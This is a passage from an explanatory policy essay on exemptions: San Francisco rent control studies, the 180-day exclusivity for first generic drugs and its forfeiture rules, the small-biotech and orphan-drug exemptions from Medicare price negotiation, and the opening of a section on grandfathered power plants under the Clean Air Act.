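| Tenants in 1993 | Fast-rising areas | Other areas |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 40–65, at least four years in the flat | +6.2 | +4.1 |
| Aged 40–65, under four years | −10.7 | +1.0 |
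| Aged 20–39, at least four years | +1.8 | +0.7 |
| Aged 20–39, under four years | −0.3 | +3.9 |

Older, long-standing tenants benefited most. But older tenants who had recently moved to an area where rents were rising fast became much less likely to stay, despite the rent cap. Diamond and colleagues infer that landlords tried hardest to remove tenants where market rents had risen furthest above capped rents. The effect on staying in the city was larger for Black and Hispanic tenants than for white tenants, though the researchers had to guess race from names and neighbourhoods, and the sample included few Black tenants.

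In the 2018 model, the cap was worth about $6,700 a year to each older tenant and $2,300 to each younger one, averaged over 1995 to 2012. These sums include payments from landlords to tenants who agreed to leave, which make up 30% of the older group's gain and 45% of the younger group's. The researchers did not observe these payments but inferred them from how often tenants moved out, so a tenant evicted without compensation would appear in the model as having taken a payment.

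### Later renters and richer arrivals

The model estimated that sitting tenants gained $2.9 billion in total and that higher rents cost all renters the same amount. People who did not yet live in San Francisco, and so had no vote in 1994, paid 42% of that cost, or about $1.2 billion. Renters already living in the city paid the rest, including some in newer buildings whom the measure did not protect.

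The matching totals make the policy look like a pure transfer because they leave out a group that gained. Preston and Singh, who worked for the renters' organisation Tenants Together, object that the study ignores everyone who moved into a newly covered flat after 1994. These tenants paid the market rent at first, since landlords could reset it between tenancies, but the cap then limited their increases. Diamond and colleagues acknowledge the omission and say these gains were probably large. The cost total also depends on the estimated 5.1% rent increase, and would fall to about $2 billion if the increase were 3.5%.

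Converted and rebuilt housing seems to have attracted richer residents. In 2015, people in the covered buildings had come from neighbourhoods where income per person was 2.8% higher than in the neighbourhoods the comparison group had come from. Only about 15% of the covered housing had been upgraded. The researchers assumed that people in the rest were no richer than the comparison group, so they attributed the whole difference to the upgraded housing and concluded that its residents had incomes at least 18% higher. However, they had no data on the residents' own incomes.

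### Small owners had fewer ways out

*Who Pays for Rent Control?*, a 2019 companion study by Diamond, McQuade and Qian, compared buildings that had a corporate owner with those owned only by individuals. The number of renters in capped flats fell by 64% in the corporate buildings and by 14% in the others. Companies mostly escaped the cap by redeveloping, which takes a lot of money up front. Individuals were more likely to convert to condominiums, perhaps because some who lived on site could avoid the city's lottery for conversion permits. Individuals who could afford neither had to accept the lower rents, so the cost fell most heavily on the modest landlords the 1979 exemption was meant to protect.

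Based on the companion study's figures, individual owners account for around 70% of the fall in capped renting, if their buildings were similar in size to those owned by companies. Each company reacted more strongly than each individual owner, but companies owned only about 9% of the buildings. The study nevertheless concludes that corporate landlords drove most of the loss of rental housing.

### Loopholes and looser caps

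Preston and Singh argue that loopholes, not rent control, caused the damage. San Francisco already limited condominium conversions to 200 a year, and investors used tenancies in common to get around the limit. If the city had closed that route and the state had restricted Ellis Act evictions, they argue, most of the lost flats would still be rent-controlled. This is persuasive about conversions, since owners cannot convert a building if the law forbids it. But closing the loopholes could also have done harm, because owners who could not take their buildings out of rent control might have spent less on maintenance.

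The strictness of the cap also matters. Gabriel and Sayantani studied San Diego after California's looser state cap took effect in 2020 and found no significant increase in condominium conversions, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *All Things in Moderation, Including Rent Control?*. Landlords there had much less to gain from converting. They can currently raise rents by 8.8% a year, compared with 1.6% under San Francisco's cap. The study also covers only a few years, whereas San Francisco's loss of rental housing built up over more than a decade.

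### A sudden loss and a scheduled one

San Francisco's small landlords were incumbents with an open-ended exemption, and they lost it within weeks of a vote. Their buildings were already standing, so they could only accept the cap, sell, convert or rebuild. A developer who knows from the start that an exemption will last fifteen years can respond before building, for instance by choosing condominiums instead of rental flats. A study that followed rental buildings through the end of their exemption would miss that response, because its sample would not include the condominiums.

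The 15% loss is therefore a poor forecast of what will happen when newer buildings in Oregon or California reach the end of their exemptions. Advance notice could make the loss larger, by giving owners years to prepare a conversion, or smaller, because investors who dislike the later cap would have avoided the building or paid less for it. The ways owners can escape the cap are a better guide than the percentage. San Francisco put old duplexes under a strict cap but left condominiums and new buildings outside it, so owners who could afford to convert or rebuild had good reason to do so.

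## The 180-day head start for the first generic drug

Since 1984, American law has rewarded the first company to challenge a brand-name drug's patents with a generic copy. For 180 days, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator, may not approve later challengers. This is a temporary privilege for one entrant, not an exemption from a duty, because the first generic maker has to meet the same safety and quality rules as its rivals. It is relevant here because the 180 days start only when the company that benefits begins to sell, and until then its rivals stay shut out. By contrast, a new apartment building in Oregon starts using up its fifteen-year exemption once people are allowed to move in, whether or not the landlord wants it to.

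### How a patent challenge earns the head start

The 1984 law, the Hatch-Waxman Amendments, created a shorter application for generics. The maker shows that its product is equivalent to the brand and relies on the brand's trials as evidence that the drug is safe and works. For each patent that the brand company has listed with the FDA, the maker must either wait for it to expire or assert that it is invalid or that the generic does not infringe it. This assertion, called a "Paragraph IV certification", is the patent challenge.

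The brand company then has 45 days to sue. If it does, the FDA generally cannot give final approval for up to 30 months, unless the generic maker wins sooner. In the meantime the FDA can grant tentative approval, which means the product is ready but its maker may not yet sell it.

A challenger that proves a patent invalid also helps every later applicant, as Judge Garcia explained in *Norwich Pharmaceuticals, Inc. v. Robert F. Kennedy, Jr* (2026), a ruling by the federal appeals court in Washington. Without a reward, each company would rather let another pay for the lawsuit. The 180-day head start goes to the first company to file a substantially complete application that includes a patent challenge. If several companies file on that first day, they share it.

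The first filer may still face an "authorized generic", which is the brand company's own drug sold without the brand name. The Federal Trade Commission's *Authorized Generic Drugs* (2011) used sales data and documents that the commission, a competition regulator, had required from more than 100 manufacturers. It found that during the 180 days, the typical generic cost 86% of the brand's earlier retail price without an authorized generic on sale, and 82% with one. Competition from an authorized generic cut the first filer's revenue by 40% to 52%.

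### How a first filer can block everyone behind it

Suppose a first filer settles its lawsuit and agrees to launch in January 2037, two years before the patents expire. A second company, whose version avoids those patents, is ready in January 2034. The FDA cannot give it final approval until the first filer has been selling for 180 days, so the second company has to wait three and a half years. The industry calls this "parking" the exclusivity.

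The brand company profits from every month of delay and can share the profit with the first filer, an arrangement known as pay-for-delay. It can pay in cash or by promising not to sell an authorized generic, which roughly doubles the first filer's revenue during its 180 days. A generic maker that would have earned $100 million competing with an authorized generic could earn about $200 million by waiting, with no risk of losing in court.

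The Federal Trade Commission found such promises in 39 of the 157 settlements that first filers made between fiscal years 2004 and 2010. The average delay was 37.9 months, and the drugs involved had a combined market of more than $23 billion. The harm to consumers was smaller than that, but the commission could not determine its size. Some of these challengers would have lost in court and had to wait until the patents expired.

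### The 2003 forfeiture rules

Congress responded in 2003 by creating six ways to forfeit the 180 days. A first filer loses them if it withdraws its application, drops its patent challenges, or makes an agreement that a final ruling finds violated competition law. It also loses them if all the relevant patents expire. The other two rules set deadlines for reaching the market and for obtaining tentative approval, and both have gaps.

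According to *A Costly 180* (Dickos, Koblitz and Karst, 2026), the marketing deadline is the later of two dates. The first is 75 days after the first filer's approval or 30 months after its application, whichever comes sooner. The second is 75 days after every patent the first filer challenged has either been found invalid or not infringed in a final court decision, or been withdrawn from the FDA's list by the brand company. If the parties settle without such a finding, the second date may never arrive, leaving no deadline.

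A later applicant with tentative approval can trigger the deadline by defeating all of those patents in court itself. But if the first filer then launches within 75 days, the later applicant, which paid for the lawsuit, still has to wait until the first filer's 180 days are over.

The approval deadline gives a first filer 30 months to get tentative approval, with an exception if it misses the date because of a change in or review of the FDA's requirements. For years the FDA applied this exception even when the change was only one of several causes of the delay. Many companies would have missed a strict deadline. Schultz and Dotzel (2022) report in *An Evidence-Based Assessment of the BLOCKING Act* that the FDA took an average of 57.6 months to review first filers' applications between fiscal years 2016 and 2020.

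Both gaps affected Xifaxan, a drug for irritable bowel syndrome with sales of about $1.6 billion in fiscal 2021. Actavis, a subsidiary of the generic maker Teva, filed the first challenge for the 550 mg tablet in December 2015. It settled with the brand company, Salix, in 2018 and agreed not to launch its generic before January 2028. That date is more than 22 months before the last patent expires.

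A rival, Norwich, fought Salix in court and defeated a patent on treating irritable bowel syndrome. It lost over a patent on treating a brain condition caused by liver disease, so it left that use out of another application. In January 2025 the FDA found that the version in that application met the standard requirements for approval, but withheld final approval because of Actavis's 180 days. If Actavis launches on the first day its settlement allows, Norwich must wait until late June 2028, almost three and a half years after the FDA's finding.

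In August 2026 the appeals court agreed with the FDA that Actavis had not missed the marketing deadline. The deadline had not arrived because Actavis had challenged the liver-disease patent and nobody had defeated it, even though Norwich did not plan to sell the drug for that use. But the court rejected the FDA's lenient approach to the approval deadline. A change in requirements now excuses a first filer for missing that deadline only if it would otherwise have obtained tentative approval on time. The court sent the case back to the FDA to decide whether Actavis meets that test, and Dickos and colleagues expect the stricter test to lead to more forfeitures.

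### How quickly first generics reach the market

In *Marketing of First Generic Drugs Approved by U.S. FDA* (2021), Chahal, Patel and Shimer, all FDA staff, followed 687 first generics approved between January 2010 and June 2017. They used prescription records up to November 2019 to see when each one went on sale. The lawsuit groups in the table overlap with the patent-challenge groups.

| First generics | Number | On sale within six months of approval | On sale by November 2019 |
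|---|---|---|---|
| Waited for patents to expire | 131 | 84% | 91% |
| Challenged a patent and had the 180 days | 204 | 50% | 82% |
| Challenged a patent but were never eligible for the 180 days | 67 | 69% | 84% |
| Lawsuit settled or dismissed | 211 | 38% | 74% |
| Lawsuit decided by a court | 51 | 65% | 84% |

Companies with the head start were about 27% less likely to launch within six months than challengers that had never been eligible for it. Settlements probably explain part of this. In fiscal year 2016, 73 of 76 settlements between brand companies and first generics restricted when the generic could go on sale. A company that gets approval three years before its agreed launch date counts as slow in this study, whether or not it has the 180 days.

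The 69% group is also an imperfect comparison. Most of these companies were first to be approved because earlier filers had forfeited or given up their rights, so their drugs may have been at a different stage of the patent dispute. The results are good evidence that the head start does not guarantee a quick launch, but they don't isolate its effect on launch timing.

The study also did not count how many rivals the slow launches blocked. A first filer that delays its launch blocks no one if no other generic is ready. Because no competitor was ready for approval, the FDA had not yet decided whether another 64 patent challengers qualified for the 180 days.

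### How many challenges the reward produces

The reward delays some generics, but others might never have come early without it. *Patent challenge and generic entry* (Zhang and Zhao, 2025) estimates the number of such generics with a model based on 9,137 American drug applications from 2003 to 2022. In the model, each generic maker chooses between challenging a patent, waiting for it to expire and staying out of the market. It compares the fixed cost of each option with the profit it expects, given its chance of winning and the number of competitors. The researchers inferred these costs from companies' actual choices.

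They estimate that the 180 days bring an average profit of $5.7 million and that a challenge has an average fixed cost of $6.04 million, about $2.1 million more than an ordinary generic. The model predicts that without the head start, the share of generic applications that include a patent challenge would fall from 14.37% to 10.27%. If the total number of applications stayed the same, about seven in ten of the current challenges would happen anyway.

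Extending the head start from six months to two years would raise the rate by only one percentage point, to 15.38%, compared with the four points added by the first six months. Cutting the cost of a challenge by 10% would have the same effect as extending the head start to a year and a half.

These estimates leave out pay-for-delay. A company that expects a generous settlement has another reason to file a challenge, but that challenge may not bring patients a cheaper drug any sooner. The sales figures are also national estimates scaled up from Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes. The 4-point estimate is useful for judging whether the reward matters, but it is a poor basis for calculating the benefit to patients.

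The Federal Trade Commission also found that companies would still bring many challenges if the reward were smaller. For a brand with $130 million in sales, it calculated that a challenge is worthwhile if the challenger has a 4% chance of winning, or a 10% chance if it expects an authorized generic. The number of drugs facing their first challenge roughly doubled between 2003 and 2008, even though authorized generics were becoming common and cutting the reward by about half. Other changes in the industry could have hidden some deterrent effect, but the commission thought any such effect would be concentrated in small markets, with brand sales between $12 million and $27 million a year.

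### Starting the clock without the holder's consent

In 2017, Congress set different timing rules for generics of drugs that have little competition and no patents or exclusivities in force. The first approved company can also get 180 days of exclusivity, but forfeits it if it does not start selling within 75 days of approval. The FDA can keep approving rivals until the company starts selling. According to Chahal and colleagues, half of the products with this exclusivity were on sale within 2.5 days of approval, and three-quarters within 9.5 days.

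These companies launch quickly partly because they have no patent lawsuit to wait for, not only because of the deadline. Among the generics that waited for patents to expire, 76% were on sale in the first month after approval without any head start. But letting other companies in until the holder launches removes the main benefit of parking, because a holder that waits can no longer keep its rivals out. The FDA proposed similar treatment for the ordinary 180 days in its fiscal 2023 budget request, according to Citeline's *180-Day Exclusivity Changes Pushed In Biden's Budget Proposal*.

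The BLOCKING Act is a narrower remedy. The 2021 version would have let the FDA approve a later challenger if the first filer's 180-day exclusivity was the only obstacle and at least 30 months had passed since the first application. The first filer also had to remain unapproved even though the litigation stay no longer prevented its approval. The Act would not have helped a rival blocked by a first filer that had final approval but was waiting to launch. The FDA's study measured delays after approval, so it is weak evidence for this version of the Act.

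Schultz and Dotzel, two lawyers who once held senior posts at the FDA, argue that the Act would increase approvals but not the number of drugs on sale. They examined five drugs, including Xifaxan. In four cases, the later applicant had signed a settlement that prevented or probably prevented it from launching before the first filer. In the fifth, the later applicant lost its patent case. Their paper does not name a funder.

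However, the 180 days may have influenced those settlements. A company that cannot launch before the first filer has little reason to hold out for an earlier date. Xifaxan has also become a weaker example since 2022, because Norwich did not settle and the FDA says that Actavis's exclusivity prevents final approval of Norwich's version. Even without the exclusivity, that version might not reach the market, because Salix has filed another patent suit against Norwich.

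Schultz and Dotzel also object that an unreliable reward will attract fewer challenges. They list generics that launched long before the brand's patents expired, including 9.5 years early for the heart drug Vascepa and 7.5 years early for the multiple sclerosis drug Tecfidera. But not all of those years can be attributed to the 180 days, because another company might have challenged the same patents without them. They also cite the rise in generics' share of prescriptions from 18% to 92% since 1984, but the same law introduced the short application, which would have increased that share on its own.

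The consultancy Matrix Global Advisors estimates that one lost challenge would delay a generic by four years and cost the country $1.7 billion. The Association for Accessible Medicines, the generic makers' trade group, hosts the study on its website, and its paper *The First (Price) Cut Is the Steepest* uses the same figure to oppose the Act.

A rough calculation suggests that the Act would deter few challenges to drugs with large sales. The FDA expected it to affect five products a year, and the agency's study included about 27 first generics a year with the full 180 days. If a first filer therefore had about a one-in-five chance of losing its reward, the reward's expected value would fall by about 20%, less than half the reduction caused by an authorized generic. The risk would be higher for complex drugs such as inhalers, which take longer to review, so companies might stop challenging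 patents on those.

The proposal dates from the first Trump administration's budget request in February 2018, according to FDA Law Blog's *After a Hiatus the BLOCKING Act Is Back* (2024), which opposes it. Congresswoman Nikki Budzinski's office announced a new version in February 2025 in *Budzinski Introduces Legislation to Increase Competition and Lower Prescription Drug Costs* (2025). It would apply only to future applications and protect first filers that can show what is keeping them off the market. Bloomberg Law reported that Teva and the trade group had earlier sought protection for companies still working towards approval. Akin Gump's *Congress Takes Action on FDA Bills Ahead of August Recess* (2026) does not list the Act among the FDA bills that advanced in Congress, and the appeals court was still applying the 2003 rules that month.

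### Who pays when generics arrive late

The 180 days cost buyers much less than a long delay before they begin. Suppose a drug has brand sales of $1 billion a year and 90% of prescriptions switch to generics. If full competition cuts the generic price to 20% of the brand's, buyers save $720 million a year. During the head start, when the generic sells at 86% of the brand price, they save only $63 million in six months instead of $360 million, a loss of about $300 million. If the first filer delays the start of the 180 days for three years while rivals are ready to sell, buyers lose a further $2.16 billion in savings.

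Patients pay part of the higher price at the pharmacy if they have no insurance or owe a percentage of the price. Insurers pay much of the rest and can recover it through higher premiums. In a case over delayed generic competition to the constipation drug Amitiza, a federal jury returned an $885 million verdict for health plans against the drugmaker Takeda. Takeda replied that Medicare subsidies and its own rebates had reduced the plans' costs, according to Law360's *Takeda Says Rebates, Subsidies Cut $885M IBS Drug Verdict*. Taxpayers paid any part of the higher price that the subsidies covered.

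Later generic makers lose sales while they wait, after spending money on development and sometimes on their own lawsuits. But they also benefit from the first filer's work. Schultz and Dotzel note that the FDA reviewed later applications 12 to 18 months faster in most years, though their figures show no difference for 2019. They attribute the faster reviews largely to first filers having settled the difficult questions. A later maker that relied on someone else's patent victory has little cause to complain about a 180-day wait. Norwich has more cause, because it paid for its own case and is waiting on a 180-day period that only Actavis can start.

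## Small biotech and rare-disease exemptions from Medicare price negotiation

American drug prices usually fall when generics arrive, but some expensive drugs still have no generic a decade after approval. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 allowed the federal government to negotiate the prices of such drugs for Medicare, the public health insurance programme for people aged 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities. Congress exempted several kinds of drug. The exemption for "small biotech" drugs covers prices from 2026 to 2028, with partial protection for two more years. The exemption for rare-disease drugs has no end date, and Congress widened it in 2025.

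### How Medicare picks drugs and limits their prices

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, considers only brand-name drugs that have no generic competitor on the market. The U.S. Code's *Selection of negotiation-eligible drugs as selected drugs* also requires that at least seven years have passed since approval for a conventional chemical drug, or eleven for a biologic, a medicine made from living cells, so each new product is temporarily exempt. CMS leaves out drugs that cost Medicare less than about $200 million a year, ranks the rest by spending and picks from the top. It picked 10 drugs for the first round, with prices taking effect in 2026, and 15 for each of the next two, with prices taking effect in 2027 and 2028. From 2029 it can add up to 20 a year.

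Each negotiated price is capped at the lower of two amounts: roughly what Medicare already pays after rebates, or a percentage of the drug's average price to buyers outside the federal government. The U.S. Code's *Negotiation and renegotiation process* sets that percentage at 75% for younger drugs and 40% for drugs at least 16 years past approval. The third round ended in November 2026 with prices for 13 drugs. CMS estimates net savings of 45%, or $9.2 billion (McCrear, 2026, *CMS Sets Negotiated Prices for 13 More Medicare Drugs for 2028*).

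### A size test that ignores the size of the firm

A drug counts as "small biotech" if, in 2021, it accounted for no more than 1% of Medicare's drug spending and at least 80% of Medicare's spending on its manufacturer's drugs. CMS applies these tests separately to Part D, which covers medicines from pharmacies, and Part B, which covers medicines that doctors administer.

The table shows what happens to a hypothetical heart drug if it belongs to a conglomerate that mostly makes medical scanners, or to a young company with one other product. Both cases assume that Part D spent $1.5 billion on the drug in 2021, out of $220 billion in total.

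| | Conglomerate with 80,000 employees | Young company with 60 employees |
|---|---|---|
| Part D spending on the heart drug | $1.5 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Part D spending on the owner's other drugs | $300 million | $500 million |
| Heart drug's share of all Part D spending (at most 1%) | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Heart drug's share of spending on the owner's drugs (at least 80%) | 83% | 75% |
| Exempt from negotiation | Yes | No |

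Of the two companies, only the conglomerate qualifies. An affiliation rule requires CMS to count a manufacturer together with its sister companies, but CMS adds up only Medicare spending on their drugs, so the conglomerate's scanners, employees and foreign sales make no difference.

The 1% limit is also generous. PCMA, the trade group for pharmacy benefit managers, which negotiate drug prices for insurers, put it at $2.2 billion to $2.5 billion a year for Part D in *Inclusion vs. Exclusion from the IRA Medicare Direct Negotiation Drug List*. PCMA pointed out that OxyContin, Purdue Pharma's opioid painkiller, might qualify. It identified 14 Part D drugs that could meet the tests, and no Part B drugs.

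Congress passed the Act in August 2022, so no company could rearrange its 2021 sales to qualify. Because the test always uses 2021 sales, a drug stays "small" however much its sales have grown since. Later entrants get nothing from the exception, but they hardly need it yet, because the seven-year wait prevents CMS from selecting a drug approved in 2023 until 2030. The exception mainly protects companies that already depended on one drug when Congress introduced negotiation, so it is closer to temporary grandfathering than to help for new entrants.

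### Thirteen approvals in three rounds

Four drugs qualified for the small biotech exception in the first round, according to Citeline's *'Small Biotech Exception' From Medicare Price Negotiation Granted To Four Drugs*. Four qualified in the second, according to KFF's *FAQs about the Inflation Reduction Act's Medicare Drug Price Negotiation Program*, and five in the third, according to CMS's *Medicare Drug Price Negotiation Program* (2026). Manufacturers must reapply for each round, so the same drug may be counted more than once.

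The counts probably overstate how many drugs the exception kept out of negotiation. CMS would have selected an exempt drug only if Medicare spent enough on it to put it near the top of the ranking. In the third round, the lowest-ranked drug selected was Cimzia, an arthritis treatment on which Medicare spent about $787 million in a year. A qualifying drug with lower spending would not have been selected even without the exception.

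When the exception removes a drug from the list, CMS selects the next one in the ranking. Suppose an exempt drug with $2 billion of yearly spending is replaced by one with $800 million, and that negotiation would cut either price by 45%. Medicare forgoes $900 million a year in savings on the first drug and saves $360 million on the second, for a net loss of $540 million a year. The second drug's manufacturer also bears part of the cost, because its price falls at least a year earlier than it otherwise would have.

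### The price floor for 2029 and 2030

Negotiated prices are phased in when the exception ends. If a small biotech drug gets its first negotiated price in 2029 or 2030, that price can't be less than 66% of the drug's 2021 price to buyers outside the federal government, adjusted for inflation. Suppose the adjusted price and the drug's current price are both $1,000 a month, so the floor is $660. The ceiling for a ten-year-old drug is at most $750, which leaves up to $90 to negotiate over. The ceiling for an eighteen-year-old drug is at most $400, which is at least $260 below the floor.

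CMS proposed a solution in June 2026, described in the law firm Hogan Lovells's *CMS issues first proposed rule for the IRA's Drug Price Negotiation Program* (2026). Where the ceiling is below the floor, CMS would recalculate the ceiling without the 2021 price. If the new ceiling was still below the floor, CMS would raise it to match. The eighteen-year-old drug would then cost exactly $660, at least 65% more than the ordinary maximum. If Medicare's insurers already paid $600 for it after rebates, the negotiated price would save them nothing. Manufacturers would also have to reapply for the floor and report any acquisitions since 2021.

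The floor can affect prices after 2030. A negotiated price rises with inflation each year until CMS renegotiates it or a generic enters the market, so a drug that starts at $660 in 2029 may stay near that level in real terms for years. A small biotech drug that CMS first selects for 2031 gets no floor.

In the same proposal, CMS (2026) confirmed that the full exception ends with 2028 prices and left it out of the new regulations. *CMS makes it official, codifying Medicare drug price negotiations established under IRA* (Kansteiner, 2026) reports that the agency finalised its rule for the programme in November. The sunset clause will first apply to the next selection of drugs. CMS must choose up to 20 more by 1 February 2027, according to The Priority Review's *CMS finalizes Medicare drug price negotiation rule for prices effective in 2029* (2026), and these can include drugs that qualified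 for the exception.

### What happens when a larger company buys the manufacturer

A drug loses the exception if another manufacturer buys its maker after 2021, unless the buyer qualifies for special treatment under a separate Medicare discount programme. The loss takes effect at the start of the next insurance year. The drug also loses its price floor.

This clause stops a large company from buying an exemption that it couldn't have obtained for its own drugs. It also reduces the price a large company will pay for a small one, which hurts the many small-company investors who hope for such a sale. If the exemption is worth $300 million to the current owners, a large buyer will offer up to $300 million less than if the exemption survived the sale. The scanner conglomerate in the earlier example still keeps its exemption, because it already owned the drug in 2021.

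Marketing agreements may offer a way around the clause. PCMA found at least one drug for which a small company held the approval while a larger one received some or all of the revenue. Because the larger company hasn't acquired the small one, the drug can keep its exemption if CMS attributes the spending to the small company.

### A bill to replace the exception in 2029

The *Small Biotech Innovation Act*, which Bill Cassidy introduced in the U.S. Senate's 2025 session, would create a new exemption starting in 2029, with no sunset clause. To qualify, a company could have no more than five drugs of the kind that face negotiation, and would have to spend a minimum share of its net revenue, averaged over three years, on research and development. The minimum would be 30% for a company with one such drug and would rise by ten percentage points for each additional drug, up to 70% for five.

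These tests better match the stated aim of protecting small research companies. The conglomerate would probably fail them, since its scanner sales would count as revenue. But the bill has no limit on revenue or staff, and it doesn't count drugs too new for negotiation. A company with $10 billion in revenue and a dozen new drugs could still qualify if it spent $3 billion on research and only one of its drugs was old enough for negotiation.

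Under the bill, a company could also lose its first drug's exemption when a second drug becomes eligible. A company with $1 billion in revenue and one eligible drug would have to spend $300 million on research to exempt it. A second eligible drug would raise the requirement to $400 million, and if the company spent less, both drugs would lose their exemption. Unlike the current exception, this one would be open to companies that entered the market after 2021.

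Congress had not changed the 2028 end date when CMS wrote its proposal in June 2026. However, the bill shows that some lawmakers want to replace the three-year exemption with a permanent one before it expires.

### The rare-disease exclusion and its expansion

American law gives special incentives for "orphan drugs", which treat diseases that affect fewer than 200,000 people in the country. Under the 2022 Act, a drug was exempt from negotiation if the FDA had designated it for only one rare disease and approved it for nothing else. Sachs, Adler and Frank (2023), in *A holistic view of innovation incentives and pharmaceutical policy reform*, explained that this narrow wording was meant to stop companies from adding rare-disease uses to a common drug to avoid negotiation.

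The tax and budget law of July 2025 changed the rare-disease exemption in two ways, starting with prices for 2028. A drug can now treat any number of rare diseases and remain exempt, as long as it has no approval for a common one. If it later gets such an approval, the seven- or eleven-year wait starts from that date instead of from the drug's first approval. KFF's *People with Medicare Will Face Higher Costs for Some Orphan Drugs* (2025) calculated the effect on three cancer biologics. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropy active in drug-price policy, partly funded the work.

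| Drug | First approval | First approval for a common disease | Earliest selection, old rule | Earliest selection, new rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keytruda | September 2014 | October 2015 | 2026 | 2027 |
| Opdivo | December 2014 | March 2015 | 2026 | 2027 |
| Yervoy | March 2011 | April 2018 | 2026 | 2030 |

Opdivo was approved only for rare diseases for just three months, but this delays its price negotiation by a full year. CMS selects drugs once a year, by 1 February. Opdivo's eleven-year wait would have ended just before the 2026 deadline if counted from December 2014, but it ends just after the deadline when counted from March 2015. Three other cancer drugs, Darzalex, Jakafi and Venclexta, are approved only for rare diseases and are now exempt indefinitely.

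CMS's list for the third round, published in January 2026, confirmed part of KFF's forecast. Neither Keytruda nor Opdivo was on it, although Medicare and its patients had spent $5.6 billion on the first and $2.0 billion on the second in 2023. If both had been eligible, they would almost certainly have replaced the two lowest-ranked drugs, Cimzia and the lung drug Anoro Ellipta, on which Medicare spent about $1.6 billion combined.

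Estimates of the wider effect are projections. *Orphan Drug Loophole Shields Blockbuster Drugs From Price Negotiations* (Myshko, 2025) reports a study by Kaltenboeck and Chen, who examined 645 brand-name drugs and projected which would cost Medicare at least $200 million a year by 2030. The new law would exempt nearly a third of those drugs from negotiation or delay their negotiation. Kaltenboeck and Chen counted 43 drugs that could be exempt and 10 that could be delayed, and those 10 cost Medicare $13.8 billion in 2023. A second study, by University of Washington researchers, identified at least 13 affected drugs with projected spending of more than $33 billion in 2024, according to the lobbying email *Dose of Reality*. Myshko's article mentions delays of up to ten years, but the approval dates of Keytruda and Opdivo imply a delay of only one year for each.

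Congress has enlarged the rare-disease exemption, which was already permanent, but has so far let the small biotech exception run towards its end. One possible reason is that the rare-disease change helps Merck, Bristol Myers Squibb and Johnson & Johnson. KFF describes the change as the result of a lobbying campaign by the industry and some patient groups. Three Democratic senators have proposed reversing it in the *No Big Blockbuster Bailouts Act* (2025), published by the office of Senator Peter Welch.

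### The cost to taxpayers and patients

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of legislation for Congress, first put the cost of the 2025 expansion at $4.9 billion over ten years. In October 2025 it raised the estimate to $8.8 billion, though people still quote the earlier figure as "about $5 billion". The first estimate had left out Keytruda, Opdivo and Darzalex, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Expanded price negotiation exemption for orphan drugs to cost Medicare $8.8B*.

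The cost is much smaller than the $17.5 billion that Medicare and its patients spent in 2023 on the drugs KFF expects the change to affect. Negotiation would have saved only part of that spending, it is delayed by only a year for some of the drugs with the highest spending, and CMS negotiates over other drugs in their place. The estimate could change again. CBO reported in 2026 that negotiation and a related rebate rule had saved less than it first expected. If negotiation saves less, exempting a drug from it also costs less.

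Patients' share of the cost depends on which part of Medicare covers the drug. In traditional Medicare, patients owe 20% of the price of a Part B drug. KFF calculates that a 22% discount on Keytruda, the average in the first round of negotiation, would cut a patient's charges by about $3,300 a year. But most patients have additional insurance, so their insurers would receive much of that saving.

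Part D patients stood to gain less, because their yearly costs are capped at $2,100 in 2026. A single prescription of Jakafi cost $16,700 in 2023, and a patient who owes 25% of that would reach the cap immediately. They would still reach it after a 22% discount, when their 25% share would be more than $3,200. The exemption therefore costs this patient nothing directly. Medicare and its insurers pay the difference and pass it on through taxes and premiums.

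Actual spending shows the same pattern. In its price list for the third round, also titled *Medicare Drug Price Negotiation Program*, CMS reported that Part D patients paid $522 million towards the selected drugs in 2025. The drugs' total cost before rebates was $22.3 billion, so patients paid about 2% of it.

### The case for protecting new drugs

The think tank ITIF argues that lower prices would reduce research, and its *Comments to CMS on the List of Drugs for Price Setting* (2025) cite estimates that price controls could cut early-stage cancer research by 54%. CBO projected in 2022 that the Inflation Reduction Act would reduce the number of new drugs by 1% over thirty years. Both figures are projections, and they measure different things, since most early projects never become drugs. But the gap is wide enough to suggest that the larger figure is based on much harsher price cuts or a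 much stronger reaction to them.

Sachs and colleagues argue that the Act already leaves companies enough time to profit. They cite a study in which cancer drugs took a median of five years to earn back their research costs, less than half the eleven-year wait for biologics. This is a strong argument against giving Keytruda another year, but it is weaker when applied to a company whose only successful product may have to pay for several failures. The small biotech exception is therefore better justified than its spending tests suggest.

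The original rare-disease exclusion was flawed because a drug lost its exemption as soon as the FDA designated it for a second rare disease, even if it was never approved for that disease. This gave companies a reason not to look for further uses, and the first of the 2025 changes removed it. The second change, which restarts the waiting period, is harder to defend. It rewards Merck for the order of Keytruda's approvals in 2014 and 2015, and a law passed in 2025 could not have encouraged the research behind them.

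Little evidence exists yet on how companies have responded. Patterson, McKeefer and Finegold, in *Early Patterns in Second Orphan Drug Designations*, found that 27 orphan drugs received a second designation in the six months after the law passed, over half of them for rare cancers. All three work for the National Pharmaceutical Council, a research group that drug companies fund. They did not compare the number with earlier periods, and companies had probably applied for some of these designations before the law passed. A designation is also only an early step toward an approved treatment.

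The restarted waiting period gives companies a new reason to seek approval for rare diseases first. Suppose a biologic could treat both a rare disease and a common one. If the FDA approves it for both in 2028, CMS can select it from 2039. If the company waits until 2033 to add the common disease, CMS cannot select it until 2044. As with the 180-day head start for generics, the company that benefits decides when the period starts. But by delaying, the company gives up five years of sales to the larger group of patients, who wait five years longer for an approved treatment.

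## Old American power plants exempt from new pollution limits

Lawmakers sometimes leave an exemption without an end date because they expect the exempt group to disappear. The US Congress did this in the Clean Air Act of 1970, which set strict pollution limits for new power plants but exempted existing ones. The exemption went to incumbents and left new entrants to pay for compliance, the opposite of the rent-cap exemptions for new buildings.

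For coal plants, the most expensive limit was on sulphur dioxide, a gas that forms fine particles in the air and is linked to asthma and bronchitis. Large boilers whose construction began after 1971 could emit no more than 1.2 pounds of it per million British thermal units of heat. States set the rules for older boilers and were usually more lenient. Heutel (2010), in *Plant Vintages, Grandfathering, and Environmental Policy*, explains the exemption partly by cost, since adding controls to a finished plant is more expensive than building them in. It also seemed unfair to change the rules for owners who had already built, and those owners had more political influence than companies that had not yet entered the market.

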